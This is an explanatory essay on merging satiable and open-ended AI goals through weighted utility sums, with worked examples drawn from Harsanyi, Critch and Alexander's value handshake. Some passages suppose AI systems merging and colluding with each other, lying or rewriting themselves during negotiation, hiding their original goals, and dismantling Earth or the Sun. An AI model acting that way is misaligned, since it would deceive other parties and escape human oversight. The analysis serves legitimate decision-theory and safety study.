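# Merging satiable and open-ended goals: why the open-ended goal decides what the merged agent does

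## What does it mean to merge two agents' goals?

Two agents with conflicting goals can merge instead of fighting. They build a single new agent, or rewrite themselves into one, that acts on a compromise between the two original goals. The idea comes mostly from discussions of advanced AI systems, which might be able to inspect and rewrite their own goals in a way that people cannot. But the questions it raises belong to decision theory and apply to any two parties that can bind themselves to a compromise in this way.

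Suppose an agent that wants one flourishing planet merges with an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible. The merged agent tends the planet and makes paperclips. Then it gains control of another galaxy. The planet is already doing well, and another hundred billion stars would hardly improve it, but every one of those stars could become paperclips. Whether the galaxy goes almost entirely to paperclips depends on how the agents combined their goals. Combining two goals first requires a way to write them as numbers.

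### Utility functions and their arbitrary scale

Decision theorists represent a goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick took utility to be pleasure or happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, contemporary decision theorists typically take it to be a measure of preference, so one outcome has more utility than another for an agent if the agent prefers it. These preferences have to cover gambles as well as certain outcomes, because preferences between gambles determine how far apart the numbers are.

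Suppose the planet agent faces three possible outcomes: a dead planet, a half-restored one and a flourishing one. Ranking them shows which the agent prefers, but not by how much. To measure that, we can offer it a choice between the half-restored planet for certain and a gamble that yields the flourishing planet with probability p and the dead planet otherwise, and raise p until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, and we assign the dead planet a utility of 0 and the flourishing planet a utility of 1, then the half-restored planet has a utility of 0.7. A utility function records many such choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that any agent has such a function if its preferences satisfy four conditions (roughly, that they are complete, free of cycles, continuous in the probabilities, and unaffected by mixing the same third prospect into both options).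 The agent always prefers the option with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the possible outcomes' utilities, weighted by probability.

The spacing between utilities matters even when their order stays the same. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a walker who expects rain with probability 0.6 assigns utility 0 to being wet, 5 to being dry but carrying an umbrella, and 10 to being dry with free hands. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so this walker prefers to take it. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the ranking is the same, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so a walker with these utilities prefers to leave it at home.

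Multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding any constant to all of them, leaves its choices unchanged. In the planet example, the dead planet could have been 32 and the flourishing one 212 instead of 0 and 1, just as temperature can be measured in Fahrenheit or Celsius. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rivals to expected utility, the technical phrase for this is that an agent's preferences fix its utility function "unique up to positive affine transformation".

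This freedom is harmless while the agent acts alone, but not when someone adds its utilities to another agent's. Suppose a merged agent sums the two functions and has to choose between two plans. Plan one is worth 0.9 to the planet agent and 2 to the paperclip agent, for a total of 2.9. Plan two is worth 0.4 and 3, for a total of 3.4, so the merged agent picks plan two. Multiplying the planet agent's utilities by ten doesn't change its preferences. It still prefers plan one and would accept and refuse the same gambles. But the totals are now 11 and 7, so the merged agent picks plan one.

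Nor do the preferences themselves show which scale is the right one. Alice's utilities record Alice's preferences and Bob's record Bob's, and no preferences span the two of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the assumption that Alice's 10 equals Bob's 10 to the assumption that an A in differential equations equals an A in basket weaving. So anyone who merges two agents by adding up their utilities has to supply an exchange rate from somewhere. That exchange rate is the weight, the number that multiplies one party's utility before it enters the sum. (Why merging agents would use a sum at all is a separate matter, on which the economist John Harsanyi proved a well-known theorem.)

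### Goals with and without a ceiling

When agents merge, the outcomes of interest are mostly amounts of resources. *All About Concave and Convex Agents*, an introductory essay on these types of agent, therefore treats utility as a function of the resources an agent controls, measuring how good an outcome the agent could attain with them. The agent's goal can then be drawn as a curve, which already includes the benefit of anything the agent could usefully do with its resources. If the planet agent would use a spare star system to defend its planet, the benefit of that defence counts towards the utility of having the star system.

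A utility function is bounded if it can never exceed some fixed number, and unbounded otherwise. It is linear in resources if each additional unit of resources adds the same amount of utility. The paperclip agent's utility function is linear in resources if the agent cares about the expected number of paperclips and resources turn into paperclips at a constant rate. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a proposal for making AI systems easier to strike deals with, calculates how much such an agent would have to be offered. If it believes it has a 50 percent chance of seizing the whole universe, it will give up the attempt only for at least half the universe's resources.

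Diminishing returns are a weaker property than a ceiling, though the two are easy to confuse. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich man could sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a half chance of 20,000, while a pauper could not, because each further ducat means less to someone who already has many. A utility function with diminishing returns is called concave. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes a concave agent as one that eventually barely wants more resources, which is true of many of them. But a concave function can still increase without limit. The logarithm does, because it rises by the same amount every time resources double.

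The planet agent is satiable, which is a stronger property than having a concave utility function. Its utility function is bounded, and modest resources bring it close to its maximum. Near that maximum, more resources add almost nothing to its utility, a state called saturation. A satiable agent may still prefer more to less. It would take a galaxy if offered one for free, but would give up very little to get one.

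Both parts of that definition are needed, because a ceiling far beyond anything the agent could obtain has no effect on what it does. Forethought illustrates this with a family of bounded functions that all have a ceiling of 1. The utility of wealth w, in dollars, is 1 − e^(−αw), where α is a positive number that sets how quickly the curve flattens. With α = 0.01, the first $1,000 takes the agent to 0.99995, and a second $1,000 adds almost nothing. With α = 0.000001, the first $1,000 takes it to about 0.0010, and the second adds almost exactly as much again. This second agent is roughly indifferent between $1,000 for certain and a half chance of $2,001, as a linear agent would be. The ceiling starts to affect its choices only when the sums run into the millions. In Forethought's example, an AI system sees a 50 percent chance of a successful rebellion and a 51 percent chance that humans would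 honour a promised payment. The agent with the larger α would settle for about $394, while the other would need about $3.94 million.

An agent's behavior also depends on where the available resources lie on the curve. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) consider moral views that place an upper bound on the total value of the universe. The universe is very large, possibly infinite, and probably contains a great deal of value that humanity will never affect. Humanity can therefore move the total only along a tiny stretch of the curve, and a tiny stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight. Despite the bound, a person with such a view would treat humanity's resources much as a linear agent does. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that 20 billion galaxies could be affected. An agent that cares only about one planet would reach its ceiling long before it ran out of galaxies. An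 agent whose ceiling corresponds to a trillion well-run galaxies would never come near it, so for practical purposes its goal is open-ended, like the paperclip maker's.

For mergers, the important difference is whether an agent saturates within the resources actually available. A satiable agent has a bounded utility function and comes close to its maximum with modest resources. An open-ended agent's utility keeps rising without limit as its resources grow, and the simplest example is a linear utility function.

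### The value handshake

The proposal that AI systems might settle their differences by merging is called the value handshake. The name and the standard illustration both come from Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a blog essay published on April 1 as a half-serious speculation about God. The handshake is one of five ideas the speculation requires, and it does not depend on the other four.

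In Alexander's story, humans make an AI that wants to convert the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda Galaxy make one that wants to convert it into thumbtacks. The two meet somewhere in between. If they went to war, each would risk being wiped out, and both would divert resources from paperclips and thumbtacks to weapons. The winner might be so weakened that a third party could destroy it. The loser might resort to scorched earth, and nobody knows how much damage a superintelligence could do that way; Alexander mentions vacuum collapse, which would destroy the universe. And if both AIs can accurately predict the war, they already know who would win, so there is little point in fighting it.

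A paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI could sign a treaty and take half the universe each, but Alexander thinks that two superintelligences that trusted each other could do better. If both agree that the paperclip AI has a 60 percent chance of winning and the thumbtack AI a 40 percent chance, they can replace themselves with one successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks "in a 60-40 mix". The successor can use each resource for whichever product it suits better, without trade between two owners, and it presents a united front to outsiders.

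A 60-40 mix seems easy to define in this story because both AIs are open-ended. Each wants the next galaxy as much as it wanted the last one, so 60 percent of the universe is worth 60 percent as much to the paperclip AI as the whole. (Even here the mix has a flaw, which comes from how a weighted sum treats two linear goals.) If the planet agent replaces the thumbtack AI, "a 60-40 mix" no longer has a clear meaning. Forty percent of the reachable universe is about eight billion galaxies, and the planet agent has no real use for them. It is also not obvious that 40 percent of the merged agent's attention is a quantity at all. Alexander's pair of AIs therefore does not raise the problem of merging a satiable agent with an open-ended one. Later in the essay he comes closer, imagining superintelligences across many universes that adopt an average of all their values. Some of those values would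 presumably be satiable, but he does not discuss what the averaging would do to them.

### A running example

In a small model of the problem, two parties divide R units of resources, where R is usually 1,000,000. The satiable party, B, gets x units, and its utility is x/(x + s). The open-ended party, L, gets the remaining R − x units, and its utility is R − x. The numbers are invented for illustration.

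The symbol s is the amount of resources that brings B halfway to its ceiling of 1, so a smaller s means B is easier to satisfy. The example uses s = 1, which gives the following values.

| Units to B (x) | B's utility | L's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 999,999 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 999,991 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 999,901 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 999,001 |
| 500,000 | 0.999998 | 500,000 |

B is saturated for most purposes by the time it has a hundred units, one ten-thousandth of the total, but this depends on s. If s were a billion, all million units would raise B only to about 0.001, and half of them would raise it to about half that. B would then behave almost exactly like L, even though its formula and ceiling would be the same.

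Because of the different shapes, the two parties would also accept different gambles on their own. Given a choice between 9 units for certain and a coin toss for the whole million, B takes the 9 units, because they are worth 0.9 to it and the coin toss is worth about 0.5. L takes the coin toss, which is worth 500,000 to it, compared with 9 for the certain offer.

When the two merge by adding their utilities, the merged agent maximises

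w · x/(x + s) + (R − x),

where w is the weight on B's utility. L's utility always counts at 1 per unit of resources, so w expresses how many units' worth of L's utility the merged agent would trade for taking B from nothing to its ceiling. As the scale of a utility function is arbitrary, no particular value of w is built into the parties' preferences. They have to settle it between them.

Actual agents would fit these formulas loosely at best. Forethought notes that maximising expected utility exactly is generally computationally intractable, and that the preferences of real AI systems may be messy and context-dependent. The model isolates the effect of having one agent whose utility levels off early and another whose utility keeps rising linearly.

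### Three things "dominance" could mean

The claim that the open-ended goal dominates a merged agent could be about shares, control or satisfaction, and it can be true in one of these senses but false in another.

Shares are the easiest to observe, but they can be a poor guide to satisfaction. If B gets 99 units and L gets the rest, 99.99 percent of the resources, B still has 99 percent of its maximum possible utility. An equal split would give B 499,901 more units and raise its utility by less than 0.01, while L would lose about half of what it had. Satisfaction depends on where each party ends up on its own utility curve, so a satiable party can be very well satisfied with a tiny share. This is part of why *All About Concave and Convex Agents* describes concave agents as easier to make shared plans with, since they "mind less having to share". Comparing the two parties' satisfaction takes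 some care, because B's utility has a maximum and L's does not. L can be called half satisfied only relative to the R units available.

Control concerns what the merged agent does with the next unit of resources it acquires or the next risk it is offered. Suppose the parties sign a deal that permanently reserves 500,000 units for B and devotes everything gained afterwards to L. B would then have half of the resources and nearly all the satisfaction it is capable of, but no influence over what the agent does with a newly acquired galaxy. For a merged agent, "dominance" properly refers to this control over additional resources and risks. An open-ended goal can dominate in this sense while the satiable party is well off, so whether B is well off has to be worked out separately.

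## Why would merging agents maximise a weighted sum?

A merged agent could combine two utility functions by adding them, multiplying them, or always raising whichever is lower. Discussions of merging usually start from the sum. The idea that AIs could become one agent by combining their utility functions dates to 2009 at the latest, according to the forum post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. The justification for using the sum is a theorem about groups of people from Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

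### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem has four premises. Each party maximises expected utility. The merged agent does so too. All of them assign the same probabilities to events. And whenever every party likes one option at least as much as another, so does the merged agent. It follows that the merged agent's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, with no negative weights. For two parties it has the form

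U = a · u_B + b · u_L + c,

where c is a constant that affects no choices. If b is positive, dividing by it gives the sum in the running example, with w = a/b.

If two prospects are equally good for B and equally good for L, the fourth premise makes the merged agent indifferent between them, so its utility for a prospect can depend only on the pair of numbers (u_B, u_L). Now take a lottery that yields one outcome with probability p and another otherwise. Its value to each party is the average of the two outcomes' values, weighted by p and 1 − p. The same is true for the merged agent, because it also maximises expected utility. The rule that turns the parties' two numbers into the merged agent's one number must therefore preserve averages. The only rules that do so multiply each number by a constant and add the results, perhaps with a further constant. A negative multiplier would make the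 merged agent reject something that helped one party without harming the other, which the fourth premise forbids.

Multiplying the utilities instead of adding them violates the premises. Suppose both parties have utilities between 0 and 1. One plan gives each of them 0.4, and a coin toss gives one of them 1 and the other 0. The coin toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5, so both prefer it. But the product of their utilities is 0.16 under the plan and 0 however the coin lands, so an agent that maximised the expected product would choose the plan.

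Harsanyi's claim that the theorem supports utilitarianism is controversial. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1977 and 1986 that Harsanyi's results were hardly relevant to social ethics (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2018). Merging agents can ignore this dispute because their utilities only have to represent their preferences, and the sum doesn't have to measure anyone's welfare.

### The shape of the Pareto frontier

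Harsanyi assumes that the merged agent maximises expected utility. People discussing AI merging on forums often reach the same result without that assumption, by asking what the original parties would agree to build. If one design is better for both parties than another, they have no reason to build the worse one. They should therefore end up on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which neither party can gain without the other losing.

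We can see how the frontier leads to weighted sums by plotting each policy the merged agent might follow as a point, with one party's expected utility on each axis. Suppose there are only three policies, at (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Neither of the first two is better than (4, 4) for both parties, but no weighted sum selects (4, 4). With weights a and 1 − a, it scores 4, while the other two score 10a and 10(1 − a), at least one of which is 5 or more. But if lotteries are allowed, the parties can choose between the first two policies by flipping a fair coin. This gives each party an expected utility of 5, so (4, 4) is no longer on the frontier.

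Lotteries make every point on the straight line between two attainable points attainable too, so the attainable set is convex, meaning it has no dents. Through any point on the upper right edge of a convex set, we can draw a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The slope of the line is an exchange rate between the two utilities, and the point maximises the weighted sum that uses that exchange rate.

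In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) proves this for a machine that two parties build to act for them both. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises some weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. (Critch counts a policy as Pareto optimal unless some other policy is better for both parties, which is slightly more lenient than the definition above.) The proof assumes the machine can draw a random number at the start and use it to choose a policy once and for all.

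In the running example, the frontier is a curve. At the split that gives B 99 units, giving B another unit lowers L's utility by 1 and raises B's by about 0.0001. The exchange rate there is therefore about 10,000, and a merged agent with w = 10,000 chooses that split. With w = 100, it would choose the split that gives B 9 units.

The weights also have to be the same across everything the parties do. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies agents who live too far apart to affect one another but may still want to compromise. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's utility is the total number of units they spend on her goal. Bob has diminishing returns: if either of them spends y units on his goal, that adds √(2y) to his utility. If each spends everything on their own goal, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. If Alice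 instead moves half a unit to Bob's goal and Bob moves one unit to hers, Alice gets 10.5 and Bob gets about 3.83. They can keep making swaps that benefit them both until they trade Alice's utility against Bob's at the same rate. Treutlein proves that, when the frontiers are smooth, agents who maximise differently weighted sums always miss some of these mutual gains.

### What the theorem leaves open

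Neither argument determines the weights. Critch points out that maximising one player's utility without regard for the other is Pareto optimal, though no two nations would agree to it. According to the forum essay *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, Harsanyi's original theorem allows some people to have more weight than others, and giving everyone equal weight takes an extra assumption. Even that assumption would do little to determine the weights for merging agents, because the scales of their utility functions are arbitrary.

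The parties can also choose an outcome first and derive the weights from it. They might use Nash bargaining, which selects the point on the frontier that maximises the product of their gains from the deal. Treutlein also prefers this order. Where the frontier is smooth, its slope at the chosen point determines the weights uniquely. Some forum participants object that the weighted sum is then only a rationalisation of a choice made on other grounds.

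They are right about how the choice comes about, so Harsanyi's theorem can't predict what the parties will agree on. But if the parties build an expected utility maximiser to carry out their agreement, it will use the weights in its later decisions, including ones the parties never discussed. The parties could instead build an agent that bargains afresh over each decision, but it may trade the two utilities off at different rates on different occasions, and so miss the kind of gain that Alice and Bob found.

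### The 60-40 problem

The sum works badly for two linear goals. In Alexander's story, the paperclip AI and the thumbtack AI agree on a 60-40 mix, which suggests that their successor should maximise

0.6 × paperclips + 0.4 × thumbtacks.

Suppose the successor has a million units of resources, and each unit makes either one paperclip or one thumbtack. Making 600,000 paperclips and 400,000 thumbtacks scores 0.6 × 600,000 + 0.4 × 400,000 = 520,000. Making only paperclips scores 0.6 × 1,000,000 = 600,000. The successor therefore makes no thumbtacks, and the thumbtack AI gets nothing in return for giving up a 40 percent chance of winning the universe.

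Other weights don't help. If the weight on paperclips is above 0.5, the successor makes only paperclips, and if it is below 0.5, only thumbtacks. At exactly 0.5, every division scores 500,000 and the successor is indifferent, because the frontier is a straight line and any line that touches it at an interior point without crossing it touches it everywhere. An indifferent successor might choose the 60-40 division, but if one product took even slightly fewer resources to make, the successor would make only that one.

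Some forum participants think that truly linear agents should accept this. Suppose the two AIs are equally strong, and neither knows which product will take fewer resources to make. A successor with equal weights will make only that product. The paperclip AI then has a 50% chance of getting the whole universe, and gets it only when paperclips are the easier product to make, so it slightly prefers this to a guaranteed half. The resources needed may also vary from place to place. With weights of 0.6 on paperclips and 0.4 on thumbtacks, the successor makes thumbtacks wherever a unit of resources yields more than 1.5 times as many thumbtacks as paperclips, so a universe with varied conditions could contain plenty of both. However, the parties have to set the weights before they know these yields, and if one goal proves much easier to serve everywhere, the other gets nothing.

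Forum participants have also proposed ways to repair the sum. One is to add a tie-breaking rule, so that the successor maximises the equal-weight sum and chooses the option with the most paperclips when several tie. This removes the indifference, but the successor then picks one end of the flat frontier rather than a point in the middle.

A lottery over weights can give both AIs an intermediate expected outcome. Before they merge, the AIs agree on a probability for each set of weights, draw once, and build the selected successor. Here they would build a paperclip maximiser with probability 0.6 and a thumbtack maximiser with probability 0.4. To a linear paperclip AI, a 60 percent chance of a million paperclips is worth as much as 600,000 for certain. Both AIs get the odds they would have had in a war, without the losses of fighting one. The draw has to come before the merger, because an expected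 utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery to the best of its prizes, so the finished successor would have no reason to hold one. The loser of the draw would like to back out, so the lottery is only as reliable as the parties' ability to bind themselves to its result.

Some pairs of goals need a lottery even though neither goal is linear. In a case from the early discussions, one AI gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 percent of the accessible universe becomes paperclips, and 0 otherwise. The other has the same goal for staples. No division of the universe can satisfy both AIs, and an even split would give each a utility of 0. Tossing a coin to decide which goal to pursue gives each an expected utility of 0.5.

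Critch suggests a different remedy, which is to change the parties' utility functions very slightly so that the frontier curves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the successor counts P paperclips as P − P²/10⁹ and T thumbtacks as T − 1.5 × T²/10⁹, and weights the two equally. With a million units to use, its single best division is now 600,000 paperclips and 400,000 thumbtacks, and the adjustment lowers each count by less than a tenth of a percent. But the frontier is still almost flat, so the result is very sensitive to costs. If thumbtacks become 0.3 percent harder to make, the successor goes back to making only paperclips.

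In the running example, B's diminishing returns keep the frontier between B and L curved throughout, so each w determines a single split and we need none of these repairs.

### Parties with different beliefs

Harsanyi's premise that everyone assigns the same probabilities is essential. Critch illustrates this with a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake, 30 from all of it and 0 from none. Alice thinks the cake is 90 percent likely to look red to the robot's sensors and 10 percent likely to look green. Bob believes the opposite. An even split gives each of them 20. If the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each is 90 percent confident of getting it, and so expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27.

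A robot with fixed weights can't follow this policy, because once it sees the cake, the colour doesn't affect how much either owner would enjoy it. If Alice's share of the total weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot always splits the cake evenly. It always gives Alice everything if her share is above two thirds, and Bob everything if it is below one third. At either boundary, two of these options tie, but Critch checks that no way of breaking the ties gives both owners 27.

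To get the better policy, the robot has to multiply each owner's weight by the probability that owner had assigned to what the robot observed. If the weights start at 0.5 each, seeing a red cake changes Alice's to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake now scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, compared with 10 for an even split.

Critch proves that every Pareto optimal policy evaluates each party's utility using that party's own beliefs, and over time shifts weight towards the party whose predictions come true. This resembles Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, except that it also changes how much each party's goals count. Critch compares it to settling a bet. If the parties share the same beliefs, they assign the same probability to everything the machine observes, so the ratio of their weights never changes, which gives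 Harsanyi's fixed sum as a special case.

The shift can be large in the running example. Suppose B and L merge with w = 10,000, and the merged agent makes some observations before it divides the million units. If L had thought those observations 100 times as likely as B had, w falls to 100, B's share drops from 99 units to 9, and its utility drops from 0.99 to 0.9. If B had instead thought them 100 times as likely as L had, w rises to 1,000,000, and B receives 999 units and a utility of 0.999. B loses ten times as much utility in the first case (0.09) as it gains in the second (0.009), because its utility was already close to its maximum.

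Critch assumes that each party knows what the other believes and has already decided not to change its mind. This is unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen evidence she hasn't, because she would want to learn from him and might even give up some of her weight for the information. Critch leaves this case as an open problem. The running example otherwise assumes shared beliefs, so w stays fixed.

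### Agents without explicit utility functions

A more basic objection is that real AI systems may have no utility functions to add up. A neural network might behave as though it had a goal, but the goal might be so entangled with the rest of the network that nobody, including the system itself, can extract it. In that case, talking about AIs merging their utility functions may make no more sense than talking about people merging theirs.

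Defenders of the idea reply that systems can merge without writing their goals down as formulas. If each of two systems can isolate the part of its network that evaluates outcomes, they can build a successor that maximises a weighted average of the two evaluations. But they would probably have to understand those parts, not just run them, to bargain over the weights. Some defenders also expect self-improving systems to acquire explicit goals eventually, because such goals are harder for others to manipulate and make coordination easier.

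Even systems that can't isolate their goals could negotiate over a successor and build it together. Both would monitor the construction, check that the new system matches the agreed design, then hand over their resources and shut down. This would protect them against a last-moment switch, but not against lies during the negotiation. A party could exaggerate how much it needs, or rewrite itself beforehand so that the exaggeration becomes true. The other party could try to work out its original goal from its training records, but it's unclear whether this would succeed, because the first party may be just as good at hiding that goal. And if the successor is a network that neither party can interpret, they won't be able to predict what it will do from watching its construction.

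The argument for a weighted sum holds even if nobody writes the utility functions down. An agent whose preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions has a utility function, however it works internally. If both parties have such preferences, and the successor's policy does not maximise any weighted sum of their expected utilities, then some other policy would be better for both of them. But without explicit functions, they may be unable to find or recognise that policy. If their own preferences are inconsistent, they may have no well-defined Pareto frontier to aim for.

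## Why does the open-ended goal take over a weighted sum?

In the running example, a merged agent with w = 100 gives B 9 of the million units, and one with w = 10,000 gives B 99. B would get the same amount if there were two million units or a trillion, and L would get the rest.

### How the merged agent divides its resources

Suppose w = 100 and the merged agent hands out its units one at a time, giving each to the party for which it adds more to the sum. A unit given to L always adds 1. The first unit given to B raises B's utility from 0 to 0.5, which adds 50 after weighting. The second adds about 17. The ninth adds 1.11, but the tenth would add only 0.91, so B gets nine units and L gets every unit after that.

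Calculus gives the same answer for any weight. The rate at which a party's utility rises as it gets more resources is its marginal utility. B's is s/(x + s)², and the merged agent multiplies it by w. L's is always 1. To maximise w · x/(x + s) + (R − x), the merged agent gives B resources until B's weighted marginal utility has fallen to 1:

w · s/(x + s)² = 1, so x = √(ws) − s.

If w is no larger than s, B's weighted marginal utility never exceeds 1, and B gets nothing. If R is smaller than √(ws) − s, B gets everything. In all other cases R makes no difference to what B gets, as these figures for w = 100 and s = 1 show.

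| Total units (R) | Units to B | Units to L | B's share | B's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 0.83 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 100 | 9 | 91 | 9% | 0.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 9 | 999,991 | 0.0009% | 0.9 |

Economists call this kind of utility function quasi-linear, because it is linear in one good and curved in another. CORE Econ's *Leibniz 5.4.1* gives the example of a farmer, Angela, whose utility is v(t) + c, where t is her free time, c is the grain she consumes, and v is an increasing function. In *Leibniz 5.7.1*, Angela pays rent in grain. She takes the same amount of free time however high the rent is, and would do so even if the government paid her a subsidy instead. Only her grain consumption changes. In the merged agent, B's resources correspond to Angela's free time, and L's resources correspond to her grain.

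Losses also fall on L first. If the merged agent loses 999,900 of its million units, B still has 9, while L drops from 999,991 to 91. B is like a company's creditors, who have first claim to a fixed sum, and L is like the shareholders, who own whatever remains. Because B comes first, the merged agent's early behavior can be misleading. It makes no paperclips until it has more than nine units, so someone who watched it while it had only five would see it spend everything on the planet and might mistake it for the original planet agent.

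*All About Concave and Convex Agents* similarly conjectures that a person's utility becomes linear in resources once their immediate surroundings are about as good as they can be. Altruism, meaning preferences about things outside the person's own experience, would then become "the dominant term". The essay offers no evidence for this, but such a person would behave much like the merged agent, with self-interest as the satiable goal.

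Growth in R doesn't change B's allocation, but better technology can reduce it. Suppose L's utility counts paperclips, and a new process makes four times as many from each unit of resources. Each unit given to B now reduces the number of paperclips by four times as much, which has the same effect as cutting w from 100 to 25. B's allocation falls from 9 units to 4, and its utility from 0.9 to 0.8. A hundredfold improvement would leave B with nothing. If the same technology also let B look after the planet with a quarter of the resources, B would get 2.25 units, which would achieve as much as 9 did before, so its utility would stay at 0.9.

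### Other curves

Besides x/(x + s), a utility function can level off as 1 − e^(−x/s), which approaches its ceiling much faster, or it can rise in a straight line until x reaches s and then stay flat. The logarithm, ln(1 + x), has no ceiling. The table shows what B gets with each of these functions when s = 1 and there are enough units to go round, with B's utility in parentheses.

| B's utility function | Units to B | With w = 100 | With w = 10,000 |
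|---|---|---|---|
| x/(x + s) | √(ws) − s | 9 (0.9) | 99 (0.99) |
| 1 − e^(−x/s) | s · ln(w/s) | 4.6 (0.99) | 9.2 (0.9999) |
| x/s, with a hard cap at 1 | s | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| ln(1 + x) | w − 1 | 99 (4.6) | 9,999 (9.2) |

None of the formulas contains R. Among the three bounded functions, those that level off more sharply give B fewer units but satisfy it more fully, because the merged agent can bring B close to its ceiling before the next unit becomes more useful to L. With the hard cap, B gets one unit, which satisfies it completely.

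If B's utility always lies between 0 and 1, B's term adds at most w to the sum, whatever the shape of its utility function. Giving B x units takes x units from L, so if x were greater than w, the merged agent would do better by giving B nothing. B therefore never gets more than w units, however many there are.

The open-ended goal can take over even if B's utility has no ceiling. If B's utility is logarithmic, it can rise without limit, but the merged agent with w = 100 still stops at 99 units for B, because the 100th would add slightly less to the sum than the 1 it would add if spent on the open-ended goal. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out more generally that a linear value function eventually overtakes any that grows more slowly than in proportion to resources, even if the slower one is unbounded.

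For L to take over, B's weighted marginal utility has to fall below L's, and diminishing returns alone don't guarantee that. Suppose B's utility is ln(1 + x) + 0.02x. This function has diminishing returns, but its marginal utility never falls below 0.02. With w = 100, each unit given to B adds more than 2 to the sum, so B gets all one million units. With w = 10, B gets 11.5 units and L gets the rest.

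The same pattern can arise when one person is unsure which moral view is correct and averages several into one value function. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider someone who splits their confidence equally between one view that puts no bounds on value and two that put an upper bound on it. The result depends on how the person puts the three views on a common scale, and Moorhouse and MacAskill are cautious about drawing strong conclusions. But on the scaling methods they find most plausible, the unbounded view accounts for most of the difference in value between options that are all better than extinction.

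### If the other goal also levels off

People often hope that enormous wealth would make modest goals easy to satisfy. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) argues that a very rich world could satisfy many values almost completely with a small fraction of its income. If a state could give everyone on Earth an excellent quality of life for 0.1 percent of its GDP, going from zero to 0.1 percent would matter a great deal, and going from 0.1 to 10 percent would matter much less.

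One of Bostrom and colleagues' examples looks like a counterexample to the result above. A social planner cares mostly about consumers who want meat, and a little about animal welfare. While the economy is small, she permits factory farming because it makes meat cheaper. As the economy grows, she eventually discourages it. They suggest that if the economy becomes large enough, it might not matter how much she cares about animals, as long as she cares at all.

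In the running example, caring a tiny bit about B (w = 0.01) gets it nothing at any R, because even its first sliver of resources would add less to the sum than the same amount given to L. The planner behaves differently because her main concern presumably becomes less pressing too. Cheaper meat matters less to consumers who are already rich, so as consumers get richer, she gives up less of what she cares about most when she protects animals.

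We can reproduce this by keeping w at 0.01 and changing L's utility from R − x to ln(1 + R − x), which gives L diminishing returns. When R is 100, B gets about 0.005 units. When R is a million, B gets about 99 units and a utility of 0.99. L still has 99.99 percent of the resources, and B would get only about one part in 20,000 of any further unit. But B's allocation now grows roughly with the square root of R, so B's utility approaches its ceiling. Whether more resources help a weakly weighted goal therefore depends as much on the other goal's utility curve as on its own.

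The logarithmic L is still open-ended, but a linear L is worse for B because its marginal utility never falls, and an L with rising marginal utility would be worse still. *All About Concave and Convex Agents* remarks that it is hard to build an agent that cares about more than one thing if its drives all have increasing returns, because one will tend to outgrow the others.

### When both goals need the same thing

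So far, B and L have competed only for interchangeable resources. Bostrom and colleagues similarly restrict their argument to satiable values that face no direct opposition and compete with other values only because resources are limited. B fares much worse under the merged agent if both goals need the same specific thing.

Suppose B wants Earth left intact and L wants its matter. B's utility is 1 if Earth survives and 0 if it doesn't, so leaving Earth alone adds w to the sum, while dismantling it adds the number of units L gets from it. With w = 100, the merged agent leaves Earth alone if its matter is worth 99 units to L, but dismantles it if the matter is worth 101. B's utility is then 0, whereas it was still 0.9 when L dominated the division of interchangeable resources.

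The same limit applies to every decision the merged agent makes, including its gambles. No decision can change B's utility by more than 1, so B's term can change the weighted sum by at most w, while L's term can change it by any amount. A larger w would raise the limit, but choosing one causes other problems.

Earth being a tiny part of what the merged agent owns doesn't help B. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that superintelligences would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system is so big. He calculates that an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only about 0.000000045 percent of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion fortune, which Arnault has no reason to give just because he can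 easily afford it.

A merged agent does have a reason to leave the gap, because B's goal is part of its own. If the million units represent the Sun's whole output, leaving the gap loses about 0.00045 units, and an agent with w = 100 would accept that loss. But it wouldn't agree to every request to protect life on Earth. A commenter on the forum post *on eating the sun* objects to dismantling the Sun, arguing that most people will probably want to go on living on Earth in their physical bodies. Suppose that B shares this aim, and that leaving the Sun whole would deprive L of one percent of the million units. That is 10,000 units, a hundred times B's maximum stake, so the merged agent would dismantle the Sun.

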